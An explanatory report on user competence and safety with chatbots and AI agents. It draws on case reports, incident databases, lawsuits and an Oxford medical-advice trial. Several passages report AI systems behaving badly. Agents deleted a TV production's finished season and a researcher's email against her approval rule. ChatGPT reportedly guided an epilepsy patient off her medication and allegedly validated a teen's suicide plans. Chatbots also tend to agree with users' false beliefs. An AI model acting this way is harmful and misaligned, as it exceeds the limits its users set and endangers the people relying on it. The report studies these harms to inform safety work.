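# User competence and safety in open-ended AI systems

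## What user competence means and why it affects safety

User competence is the knowledge and habits that let a person make good requests of an AI system, check its results and limit what it can do. Almost anyone can use a chatbot for almost any subject without training or a licence, so the outcome depends on the user as well as the software. Research on this problem draws on older work on human-computer interaction, automation in cockpits and control rooms, and medical device safety.

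*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes an example of this kind of harm, a poisoning in Seattle. A 60-year-old man had read about the ill effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He then came to an emergency department convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate within a day and spent three weeks in hospital. His bromide level was about 230 times the top of the normal range, but he recovered.

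ChatGPT's exact answer is unknown because the doctors never had the conversation log. The man recalled reading that bromide can replace chloride, and the doctors suspect that the passage concerned some other purpose, such as cleaning. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* says the chatbot suggested the dietary swap outright, which is more than the case report supports. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, the answer included bromide and noted that context matters, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Chatbots may no longer make this error. Illingworth, in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (2026), put the man's question to four chatbots in an informal test and found that none made the same error, though their answers left things out.

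### Open-ended interfaces

A calculator has a fixed function, which its keys show. An infusion pump, which delivers fluids into a patient at a controlled rate, also has a fixed function but is far more dangerous. In *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that manufacturers state where each pump is meant to be used, how the fluid enters the body and which patients the pump is for. The pump's software may include a drug library that guards against dosing errors, and an alarm can sound when air enters the line. The FDA also counts the user as part of the system, along with the tubing and the patient. Despite these measures, problems with instructions, training and the interface are among those most often reported to the agency.

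An open-ended interface, such as a chat box, accepts any request and does not show users what the system can and cannot do well. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) compares such interfaces with a calculator on three dimensions: the range of functions, how precisely users must state what they want, and how predictable the output is. It also identifies three things users may not know: what the system can do, how to instruct it, and what output to expect. The last of these seems the most serious for safety, because users who do not know what a good answer looks like are unlikely to notice a bad one.

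The argument is theoretical and concerns poor results more than injuries. One example is the request "Write a toast for Taylor", which omits that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring to play golf. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the finding that people consistently underspecify their instructions, but it relies on a 2023 study, so it is weak evidence about how well newer models make up for the missing detail.

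### Asking, checking and limiting access

Skill in asking is the ability to give a system the goal, facts and context it needs. The man in Seattle may never have told the system that he meant to eat the substitute. Skill in checking, which Anthropic's reports call discernment, is the ability to notice errors, gaps and wrong assumptions in a system's output. A lack of this skill leads to overreliance, which means accepting a wrong output when the user could have found the error.

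Skill in limiting access is the ability to decide which files, accounts and powers to give a system. It matters much more with an AI agent, which can take actions such as running commands or sending email, than with a chatbot that only writes text. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) relays a Swedish newspaper's account of an agent that deleted the finished season of a television competition from a production server. The backup system had also failed, so the makers had to recut the season from raw footage. The broadcaster investigated and blamed "the human factor". The newspaper's sources are unnamed, but if they are right, somebody gave an agent the power to delete the only finished copy.

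Expertise in a subject helps mainly with checking the system's answers. A pharmacist will spot a wrong dose that other people miss. Writing good requests and limiting the system's access depend more on knowing the tool, which even AI specialists can lack. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how OpenClaw, an open-source agent, deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yue had told it to suggest deletions and wait for approval, which had worked for weeks on a test inbox. The real inbox was much larger, the instruction appears to have dropped out of the text the model could process at once, and the agent began deleting. Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer.

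Yue called this a "rookie mistake". One anecdote doesn't show how often experts make such mistakes, but it does show what tool knowledge was missing. Yue's rule was a sentence in a prompt, so it depended on the model's memory, whereas a permission setting that blocked deletion would not have. In the bromide case, subject knowledge may even have done harm. The man had studied nutrition at college, which the doctors report inspired the experiment.

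AI literacy and tenure are related to user competence and easier to measure. AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire or test. Tenure is how long a person has been using a given AI product. Someone who scores well on a literacy test or has used a product for a long time can still have bad habits.

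### The counterfactual test for naive use

Naive use is use by someone who intends no harm but lacks knowledge or habits that would have prevented it. Unintended harm results from naive use if a competent user in the same position, with the same goal, system and available information, would have avoided it. As far as anyone can tell without the log, the bromide case meets this test. A competent user would have mentioned that the substitute was for eating, or would have looked up sodium bromide elsewhere before taking it for three months.

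A sensible standard for user competence is what an ordinary person could learn in a modest amount of time and then keep doing. The choice of standard affects how many harms count as naive use. Nearly all would count if competence required a toxicologist's knowledge, and hardly any would if it meant whatever the average user does today.

Hospitals use a similar test. NHS England's *Being fair tool*, which guides decisions about staff after a patient safety incident, begins with a substitution test of whether peers with comparable experience and qualifications would have acted in the same way. If so, the inquiry normally focuses on the system rather than the individual. The tool compares the person with ordinary peers rather than with a competent user, so the two tests can give different answers about the same event. A mistake that most users would make but a competent user would avoid is naive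 use. The term doesn't imply blame, and such a mistake is also a good sign of bad design.

The definition excludes malicious use, which more skill would make worse. Carelessness is harder to separate from a lack of competence. A lawyer who knows that chatbots invent court cases and normally checks every citation might skip the check late one night, and more training would not teach that lawyer anything new. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) makes a related distinction between "use error" and "abnormal use." A use error is an action or omission that the manufacturer did not expect. It leads to a result that the user did not expect, that device failure alone did not cause, and that did or could cause harm. Abnormal use is intentional, and it is violative or reckless in a way that interface design could not reasonably control. The definition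 of use error is hard to apply to a chatbot, because a company that invites any request has seldom expected a particular action. Comparing the user with a competent user avoids this problem.

Carelessness can also become a habit. Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests without reading them after many harmless ones, and even people who understand the risk can develop it. Harm from approval fatigue counts as naive use here because competence includes habits, but more information is unlikely to prevent it.

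Other failures could not have been prevented by a more competent user, such as when nothing available to the user could have exposed a false figure, or when an agent bypasses a restriction that its user set correctly. Harm to people in crisis needs its own category because someone who is suicidal or psychotic may ask clearly and understand the reply, but needs care. NHS England likewise covers physical and mental ill health in a separate health test.

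The death of Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with severe epilepsy, is hard to classify. According to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), Wan was lonely, had lost a job and averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025. ChatGPT helped her reduce her dose of lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug, from 400 milligrams towards zero, and reassured her about warning signs. Doctors said the reduction was unsafe and could trigger seizures. Wan died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and her parents are suing OpenAI.

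On the narrow question, the test's answer is yes, because a competent user would not come off an epilepsy drug without a doctor's agreement, and Wan had not learned this from very heavy use of the product. But the "same position" has to include Wan's isolation, and a competent person with few others to talk to might also have come to trust the chatbot. Wan did check by asking about warning signs, and the answers made things worse. Wan lacked skill, but that was probably not the main problem. Treating this death simply as naive use overestimates what teaching could have prevented.

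### A simple model of harm

A short formula separates the contributions of user and system:

**expected harm per use = r × (1 − c) × s**

Here r is the chance of a harmful output, c is the chance that the user catches it in time, and s is the severity of the harm if the user doesn't catch it. Skill in checking raises c. Skill in limiting access lowers s, because an agent that cannot delete files can do less damage. Skill in asking lowers r, so r depends on the user as well as the model. For example, asking the same model "What can replace chloride?" and "What can I eat instead of salt?" carries different risks.

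Suppose a new system produces harmful outputs a tenth as often as the old one, its users check its outputs far less, and use grows fivefold.

| | Uses | Harmful outputs | Caught | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system (r = 10%, c = 0.8) | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| New system (r = 1%, c = 0.2) | 5,000 | 50 | 10 | 40 |

Uncaught harmful outputs fall from 2% of uses to 0.8%, so each use is safer, but total harm doubles if severity stays the same. If users had still caught 80% of harmful outputs, only 10 would have got through, and a catch rate of 60% would have kept the total at 20. The new system may still be worthwhile, because the formula leaves out the benefit of the 4,000 extra uses.

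A fall in c is plausible for at least two reasons. First, people may monitor an automated system less because it usually works. This is called automation complacency, and experimenters have produced it in the laboratory. Second, the errors left in a better system may be harder to see. For example, omissions of the kind Illingworth found leave no visible error on the page for a reader to notice.

The formula also treats c and s as independent, and they may not be. Suppose that half of all harmful outputs have severity 1 and users catch 90% of them, while the other half have severity 10 and users catch 10%. Using the averages (c = 0.5, s = 5.5) gives an expected harm of 2.75 per harmful output. The true figure is 4.55, because users miss most of the severe outputs. The probabilities are also hard to measure. The FDA advises device makers to judge use errors by severity, since their probability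 is very difficult to determine and many are discovered only by watching people use the device.

### Why model tests miss the user

Most safety tests of AI involve no user. According to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), testers usually probe what a model can do and how it tends to behave, one prompt and response at a time, without the interface or setting of real use. This method estimates r for prompts the testers wrote, but it does not estimate c. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that when people do take part, they typically rate outputs for harmfulness or truthfulness and do not use the system themselves. These raters are poor proxies for users because they are looking for faults, while users want an answer.

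*ChatBench* (2025) compared AI models working alone with users working with AI on the same questions. The two tests led to significantly different conclusions across subject areas and models, and an Oxford trial of medical advice found a similar gap. *ChatBench* is evidence that results from testing a model alone do not carry over to people using it, though it does not measure how much harm follows.

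The FDA recommends that makers of medical devices run final tests with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, and that they not train the participants if real users would get no training. A chatbot company that wanted to do the same would first have to define distinct groups among users who include nearly every kind of person.

### Whether design can substitute for competence

Design can change every term in the formula. A model lowers r when it asks what the chloride substitute is for. A link to the source beside a medical claim may raise c. A default setting can lower s by sending deleted files to a recoverable folder. A user who catches 20% of harmful outputs lets through four times as many as one who catches 80%, so cutting either r or s to a quarter would make up the difference, provided that c does not fall in response. Whether c falls has to be tested, and much of the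 case for using design to make up for low user competence depends on the result.

The FDA's guidance ranks safety by design first, then protective measures such as interlocks and alerts. Warnings and training come last because they rely on users' memory, and what people learn in training fades. But this ranking comes from devices with known tasks, where a manufacturer can, for example, shape a connector so that it fits only the right tube. The designer of a chat interface cannot list all the tasks people will use it for, and so cannot build a specific safeguard into the design for each one.

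The standard vocabulary for these failures comes from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997). It defines "use" as operators voluntarily switching automation on or off, and "misuse" as overreliance on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. This can confuse readers of AI policy, where "misuse" commonly means malicious use. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of overreliance in which the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene.

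"Disuse" means failing to use automation that would have helped, often after too many false alarms. Lee and See cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. The harm formula doesn't count what people lose through disuse, so a campaign that scared people away from chatbots altogether would reduce the formula's total to zero.

Parasuraman and Riley use "abuse" only for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. They add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. An employer who gives staff an agent with full access to a server and no practical way to review its actions fits that description, even if an employee makes the mistake that eventually deletes files.

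## How much recorded harm comes from naive use

Nobody counts cases of naive use. The closest substitutes are public databases of AI incidents, which researchers and volunteers compile largely from news reports, and one large study of chatbot conversations. In the databases, cases of deliberate harm far outnumber cases of user error. But a private mistake is much less likely than a deepfake to make the news, so the databases probably undercount user error.

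### Causes in 499 public incidents

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 publicly reported generative AI incidents. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC, whose editors review submissions by hand. Two of the researchers practised on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and discussed each disagreement until they reached consensus. They recorded the type of output, who was harmed, how they were harmed and every failure that directly contributed. If a report did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed someone had. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the case as though the decision had been wrong.

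| Cause | Incidents | Share of 499 |
|---|---|---|
| Any use-related cause | 301 | 60.3% |
| Malicious use | 198 | 39.7% |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 | 16.0% |
| Improper use | 23 | 4.6% |
| Contested use | 7 | 1.4% |
| Hallucination (not use-related) | 56 | 11.2% |

Malicious use means using AI to help harm others, for instance through fraud or disinformation. Undisclosed or unwelcome use breaks an expectation that a human did the work, as when students cheat. Contested use is a dispute over whether anyone used AI. Improper use, which comes closest to naive use, covers people who use generative AI for a task that calls for a licence, professional training or industry standards and fail to review the output properly. Hallucination, in which a system presents false claims as fact, falls under failures in how developers build and test models.

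These categories overlap because one incident can have several causes. The counts for the four kinds of use add up to 308, although only 301 incidents had any use-related cause. False citations in court are the clearest overlap between user and model failures, because the system invents a case and the lawyer files it without checking. Li and colleagues judged that both failures were necessary for the harm, which fits the harm formula. So nobody can divide such an incident into a user's share and a model's share, because fixing either failure would have prevented it.

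The 60% figure is a poor measure of naive use. About two thirds of those 301 incidents involved malice, and most of the rest involved people who used AI where others did not want it. People in this second group may still be competent users, as a student who cheats with a chatbot can be.

Improper use is also an imperfect substitute for naive use, because it includes carelessness by people who knew the risk. But the 56 hallucination incidents probably include some in which naive users believed a false answer they could have checked. If every hallucination and improper-use incident came from naive use, and none had both causes, the total would be 79, or 15.8%. This is an overestimate, because the court cases appear in both groups and a chatbot's false statement can harm someone who never saw the conversation.

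The coders attributed only three incidents to developers' failure to make a system's capabilities and limits clear. This low count is weak evidence against the argument that open-ended interfaces cause harm by hiding those limits, because the coders relied on news reports, which seldom describe what an interface showed the user.

Li and colleagues recommend basic AI literacy for the general public because, when two failures together cause harm, removing one can be enough to prevent it. This reasoning holds for improper use, but literacy does little to prevent malicious use, where the user already wants the harmful result. It might still help people recognise scams that target them.

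### Victims and output types

Most of the incidents harmed people who were not using the system. The largest category, harm to personal autonomy, consists mainly of impersonation and lost rights over a person's work or likeness. It appeared in 178 incidents, and in all but one the victim was someone other than the user. Political and economic harm affected society at large in all but one of 106 incidents. Only reputational harm tended to affect people who had interacted with the AI, such as lawyers who filed false citations.

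A user's skill does little to protect these outsiders. Someone whose face appears in a deepfake (fabricated media that imitates a real person) has no request to improve or answer to check. Hallucination was the most frequent cause of harm to users and developers themselves, and skill in checking answers is more useful there.

The coders recorded physical harm only nine times, including five incidents with loss of life and two with bodily injury. They recorded over-reliance as a harm in itself only once. These data give little indication that cases like the bromide poisoning exist, though such cases may also be rare in reality.

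Text was involved in 219 incidents, images in 93, video in 76 and audio in 49, while 62 combined several types. Malicious use was the leading failure for every type except text, where hallucination was prominent. Deepfakes account for much of the difference between text and the other types. Fraudsters imitated company executives to obtain money, political operators fabricated scenes involving candidates, and others made pornography of people without their knowledge.

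For a question about chatbots, the 219 text incidents are a better comparison than all 499. Li and colleagues do not say how many of the 23 improper-use incidents involved text. If all of them did, which seems likely, they make up 10.5% of text incidents, more than double their share of the whole set. The data also contain almost nothing about AI agents. The coders found only three incidents in which the output was computer code, and counted them as text incidents.

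### Broader incident counts

The proportion of malicious incidents depends heavily on which AI systems a study includes. Velázquez and colleagues (2024) used language models to classify 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds. According to Li and colleagues' summary of that work, most of the harms were not malicious, and the vast majority fell on the person interacting directly with the system. In the generative AI incidents that Li and colleagues classified by hand, most victims were not users, and malicious use was the most common single cause, though it appeared in fewer than half of the incidents. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences between generative and traditional AI, and cite a separate study of speech generators in which most harm also fell on people other than the user. Their explanation is plausible, since older systems such as driver assistance and recommendation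 engines give people less scope for abuse, but the different classification methods could also account for part of the gap.

Neither study counts naive use as a separate category, and neither does *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Hoffmann derived six mechanisms of harm from more than 200 incidents, then tested them on 200 randomly selected incidents from the AI Incident Database. The last column suggests that naive use could fall under several of these mechanisms.

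| Mechanism | Type | Could it include naive use? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design: the developer intends harm | Intentional | No |
| AI misuse: the user turns a system to harm | Intentional | No |
| Attacks on AI systems | Intentional | Sometimes, if the victim's poor settings let the attacker in |
| AI failures: errors, malfunctions or bias | Unintentional | Yes, if the user could have caught the error |
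| Failures of human oversight: a person and a machine fail together | Unintentional | Yes, and this is the closest match |
| Integration harm: a side effect of deploying AI in a given setting | Unintentional | Sometimes, but often an organisation made the decision |

Hoffmann treats intent as a spectrum from unforeseeable accidents, through negligence and recklessness, to deliberate harm, and classes doubtful cases as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. Hoffmann acknowledges that people can misuse AI without malice, such as students who use it for homework and harm their own learning, but leaves these cases out of the misuse category.

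One set of the AI Incident Database's own intent labels covers 988 incidents, marking 560 (57%) as unintentional, 416 (42%) as intentional and 12 (1%) as other. These labels cover only part of the database, which held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. An MIT analysis, which uses a language model to label incidents from the same database, puts the intentional share at about half. Malicious and accidental harm therefore seem roughly equally common across AI as a whole.

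In the AI Incident Database, "unintentional" covers any unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal, such as a system developing biases because its training data are incomplete. The label therefore doesn't imply that a user was incompetent or did anything wrong. The database attributes 253 incidents to a lack of capability or robustness, a category that would include a self-driving car failing to see a pedestrian. It lists the AI as the main cause in 699 incidents and humans in 281.

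The database also sorts incidents into seven risk domains, which give a better clue. One of them, human-computer interaction, includes "overreliance and unsafe use". It is not among the five largest domains, which contain 948 of the 988 incidents. If each incident has only one domain, the two smallest domains share the remaining 40, so overreliance and unsafe use account for at most about 4% of the labelled incidents.

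That is close to the 4.6% for improper use, but both figures come from the same database and share its gaps, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Giving each case a single label also hides mixed causes. If someone followed false medical advice, an editor could file the case under misinformation, and the count would omit the user's failure to check.

### Harm that never reaches a database

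In the data from Li and colleagues, malicious incidents outnumber improper-use incidents 198 to 23, or 8.6 to 1. The true ratio depends on how likely each kind is to enter a database. Call these chances p(malicious) and p(improper):

**true ratio = 8.6 × p(improper) ÷ p(malicious)**

If malicious incidents are 8.6 times as likely to be recorded as improper use, the two are equally common. For example, if the databases captured one in 10 malicious incidents and one in 86 improper uses, there would be about 1,980 of each. If malicious incidents were 100 times as likely to be recorded, improper use would outnumber malicious use by almost 12 to 1.

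Several modest differences can multiply to a factor of 8.6. For an incident to reach a database, somebody has to notice the harm, connect it with AI and make it public. Suppose a private mistake is half as likely as a deepfake to pass each of these steps. Its overall chance of being recorded is then an eighth of the deepfake's, which is nearly enough of a difference to reach break-even. The break-even factor is also sensitive to how incidents were classified, because only 23 were classed as improper use. If the coders had put ten more in that category, the factor would be 6.

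Harm from naive use is probably reported much less often than malicious harm. A deepfake of a politician only works if people see it, but nobody else may notice when someone takes a wrong dose at home. Li and colleagues expect databases to over-represent sensational topics such as deepfake impersonation and to miss unauthorised AI use at work, which employees have reason to hide. Hoffmann similarly argues that the media prefer incidents that attract attention. However, malicious harm also goes unreported, because victims of fraud are often ashamed and someone may never learn that a classmate has made sexual images of them. No source measures the two reporting rates, so the size of the gap is unknown.

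Many private harms would be hard to record even if everyone were willing to report them, because people may not know that they were harmed or what caused it. A patient who waits a month too long to see a doctor because a chatbot was reassuring may never learn that an earlier visit would have helped, and a small business that relies on a wrong spreadsheet formula for a year may blame its accountant. Incident databases also leave out hazards that have not yet hurt anybody, so an OpenClaw agent that its owner has exposed to the internet is not listed until somebody exploits it. Slow harm, such as a gradual loss of skill, does not fit databases that define an incident as a single event.

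AI companies could see some of this harm in their users' conversations, but they publish little. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents recorded since 2016 in three databases and compared 1,901 of them with the filings that companies must make to US securities regulators. The companies reported fewer than 2% of these incidents. Securities law requires them to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one customer's bad medical decision rarely qualifies. The paper also notes that the reports the EU requires from companies on serious incidents involving high-risk AI go to authorities, not to the public. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, likewise found too little reporting by both developers and users.

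The bromide case became public because the patient's doctors wrote it up. Other cases become public through lawsuits. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit by a Florida pastor who alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led to a delay in seeking care and then a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe new complaints from eight states and five private plaintiffs. Lawsuits are also a selective source. Few people sue over a small loss, and a complaint gives only the plaintiff's side.

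### Rates in 1.5 million conversations

Incident lists don't include the total number of AI uses, so they can't show how common harm is. Nine thousand incidents in a decade could mean that AI is very safe or that hardly anyone reports harm, depending on how often people used it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measures one kind of risk against a known total of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic.

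The study defines "disempowerment" as having inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgments that are not authentically one's own, or acting against one's values. A small model first filtered out conversations that were irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, or in which the user showed malicious intent. A larger model then rated the remaining conversations' potential to cause each kind of disempowerment, from none to severe. Anthropic gives the resulting rates in its summary of the study.

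| Potential for | What happens in the conversation | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI could lead the user to false beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user hands moral judgments to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands value-laden decisions or actions to the AI | 1 in 50 | 1 in 6,000 |

Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild reality distortion, while confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information counts as severe. Rates vary by subject. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% on health, and less than 1% on software development.

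The potential for disempowerment generally rose with the severity of four "amplifying factors". Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, was the most common of these in severe form, appearing in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe emotional attachment to the AI appeared in about 1 in 1,200, severe dependence in 1 in 2,500, and severe projection of authority (treating the AI as a master or a god, for example) in 1 in 3,900. These correlations do not show that attachment, for instance, causes people to accept false claims.

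An interaction can have the potential for harm without causing any. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a visit to a doctor, who controls access to medicines and shapes what a patient believes about an illness. The doctor has great power to mislead, but most patients come away better off. Similarly, someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message to a relative may send it and be glad.

The researchers therefore also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found such signs for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, for action distortion in 0.018%, and for value judgment distortion in none. They regard these figures as lower bounds because people who regret a decision seldom return to the chatbot to mention it.

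The classifier may, however, overcount severe cases. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but a moderate case rated as severe would also meet that standard. Severe cases are so rare that if the classifier wrongly rated even 1 conversation in 2,600 as severe reality distortion, half of the conversations it gave that rating would be false alarms.

Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. At the same volume, the 0.048% rate implies about 48,000 a day with signs of actual distortion, more than five times the 9,001 incidents that three databases recorded in a decade. The two figures measure different things, since many of those conversations led to nothing an editor would call an incident. Still, counting news stories doesn't measure how often chatbots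 mislead people.

User ratings don't reliably reveal this harm either. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than the average rated conversation. According to Anthropic, approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgments that were not their own, but users who appeared to adopt false beliefs and act on them continued to approve. People who choose to rate conversations are not typical, so the exact differences mean little. Their direction matters more, because someone who still believes a false answer has no reason to report it. This is direct evidence for the reporting bias in incident databases.

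The study excludes malicious users, but it only partly measures naive use. Users often sought the responses they got, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and rarely pushed back. A more competent user might have given the other person's side of a quarrel or asked what evidence would count against a suspicion. But the most common mechanism of reality distortion was the model's tendency to agree with the user, which a developer can reduce in training. Some users also believed that intelligence agencies were pursuing them, and lessons in asking better questions would not have met their needs. Anthropic presents user education as a complement to changes in the model. The study provides little evidence about other kinds of naive use because it excludes technical work and does not track deleted files or leaked passwords.

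### Disputes over the word "misuse"

How much harm counts as the user's fault depends partly on what "misuse" means. For Hoffmann the word implies malice, while in older research on automation it means overreliance. The EU's AI Act adds a third meaning by defining "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as using a system outside its intended purpose in a way that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of such misuse, which can include predictable mistakes by users, as well as the risks of intended use.

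This works best for a product with a narrow purpose, such as software for screening job applicants. Few uses fall clearly outside the purpose of a general chatbot, and general chatbots are not automatically high-risk under the Act. A company may try to specify which uses fall outside that purpose in its terms of use, but few people read them.

OpenAI has made such an argument in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued that August. The family alleges that ChatGPT validated, encouraged and assisted Adam's plans, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from their lawyers. Their *Complaint* (2025) includes claims of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. It also alleges that OpenAI had technology to block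 requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, among other things, had caused or contributed to any harm. It cited terms that bar minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and bar anyone from using it for self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

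Early in 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated the case with about a dozen similar ones, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that the cases were to pause until the court assigned a trial judge. Later that year, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported that the families were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

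Whether the use was foreseeable is central to the dispute. When OpenAI released ChatGPT to hundreds of millions of people, it could expect that some would be suicidal and some under 18, so the general risk is hard to call unforeseeable. A particular user's actions are harder to predict. In a Florida case over a mass shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

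Adam Raine's death belongs with harm to people in crisis, not with naive use, whatever the courts decide. Counting it as user error would also mean accepting one side's account of a case still in dispute.

### A range for naive use

The public record supports a range of estimates for the share of incidents that involve naive use. The narrow count below uses the 23 improper-use incidents from Li and colleagues. The broad count adds all 56 hallucination incidents, for a total of 79. Each row assumes that the databases miss naive-use incidents more often than other incidents, by the factor shown.

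| Extra under-reporting of naive use | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 16% |
| 3 times | 13% | 36% |
| 8.6 times | 29% | 62% |

Naive use thus accounts for about 5% to 16% of recorded generative AI incidents, and perhaps 5% to 60% of those that actually happen. The true share could be higher than 60%, because the reporting gap could exceed 8.6. The first row probably understates naive use, since it assumes that a private mistake is as likely to become public as a deepfake. These shares also give every incident equal weight, so a minor billing error counts as much as a death. Surveying a random sample of users about harm, including small losses they never reported, would narrow the range more than analyzing the same databases again.

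## What users leave out when they ask for advice

The best evidence on how people ask for medical advice comes from a randomised trial at Oxford, where researchers kept transcripts of the kind missing from the bromide case. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, February 2026) describes the trial, in which 1,298 UK adults acted as patients. Chatbots nearly always named a plausible illness when researchers gave them the full facts of a case, but people who had to describe the case themselves got much less help from them.

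### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions a patient should consider, and their combined lists became the answer key. The problems ranged from a common cold to gallstones and subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Each scenario also included irrelevant details, so participants had to pick out what mattered.

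Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions behind their choice. The researchers counted a list as correct if it included any condition in the answer key. They randomly assigned each person to one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source they would use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the NHS website. Each group supplied 600 answers, at most two per person. The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios and the same questions with no user involved.

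| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

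Command R+, which searches the web before it answers, was the worst model at naming conditions when tested on its own and the best in conversation with users, although the models' margins of error in conversation overlap.

### Losses in asking and in choosing

With GPT-4o, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell by 29 percentage points between the direct test and the conversation, then by at least another 31 points between the conversation and the user's final answer. The two drops were 32 points and at least 32 points for Llama 3, and 18 points and at least 38 points for Command R+. Roughly, the first drop came from how users and models communicated, and the second from how users chose among the suggestions.

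Part of the first fall may come from a difference in the questions, because the researchers explicitly asked for conditions in the direct test, while a participant might ask only what to do. Part of the second fall comes from participants shortening the list. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and participants listed 1.33, so a participant could drop the right one by chance.

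Still, participants were not good at choosing among the models' suggestions. The share of relevant conditions was 34.0% in the suggestions and 38.7% in participants' final answers. Someone who picked suggestions at random would have scored about 34%.

By a rough calculation, GPT-4o users would have gained more from choosing better among the model's suggestions than from asking better. If they had asked as they did but kept every relevant suggestion, about 66% of final answers would have included a relevant condition. If a relevant condition had come up in 94.7% of conversations but users had chosen as they did, the figure would have been at most about 50%. Asking and choosing probably interact, though, because a model with more facts might offer a shorter list that is easier to choose from.

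Deciding where to seek care matters more for safety than naming the illness. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical advice for patients, cites a survey by the health research group KFF. Among people who use AI for health information, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

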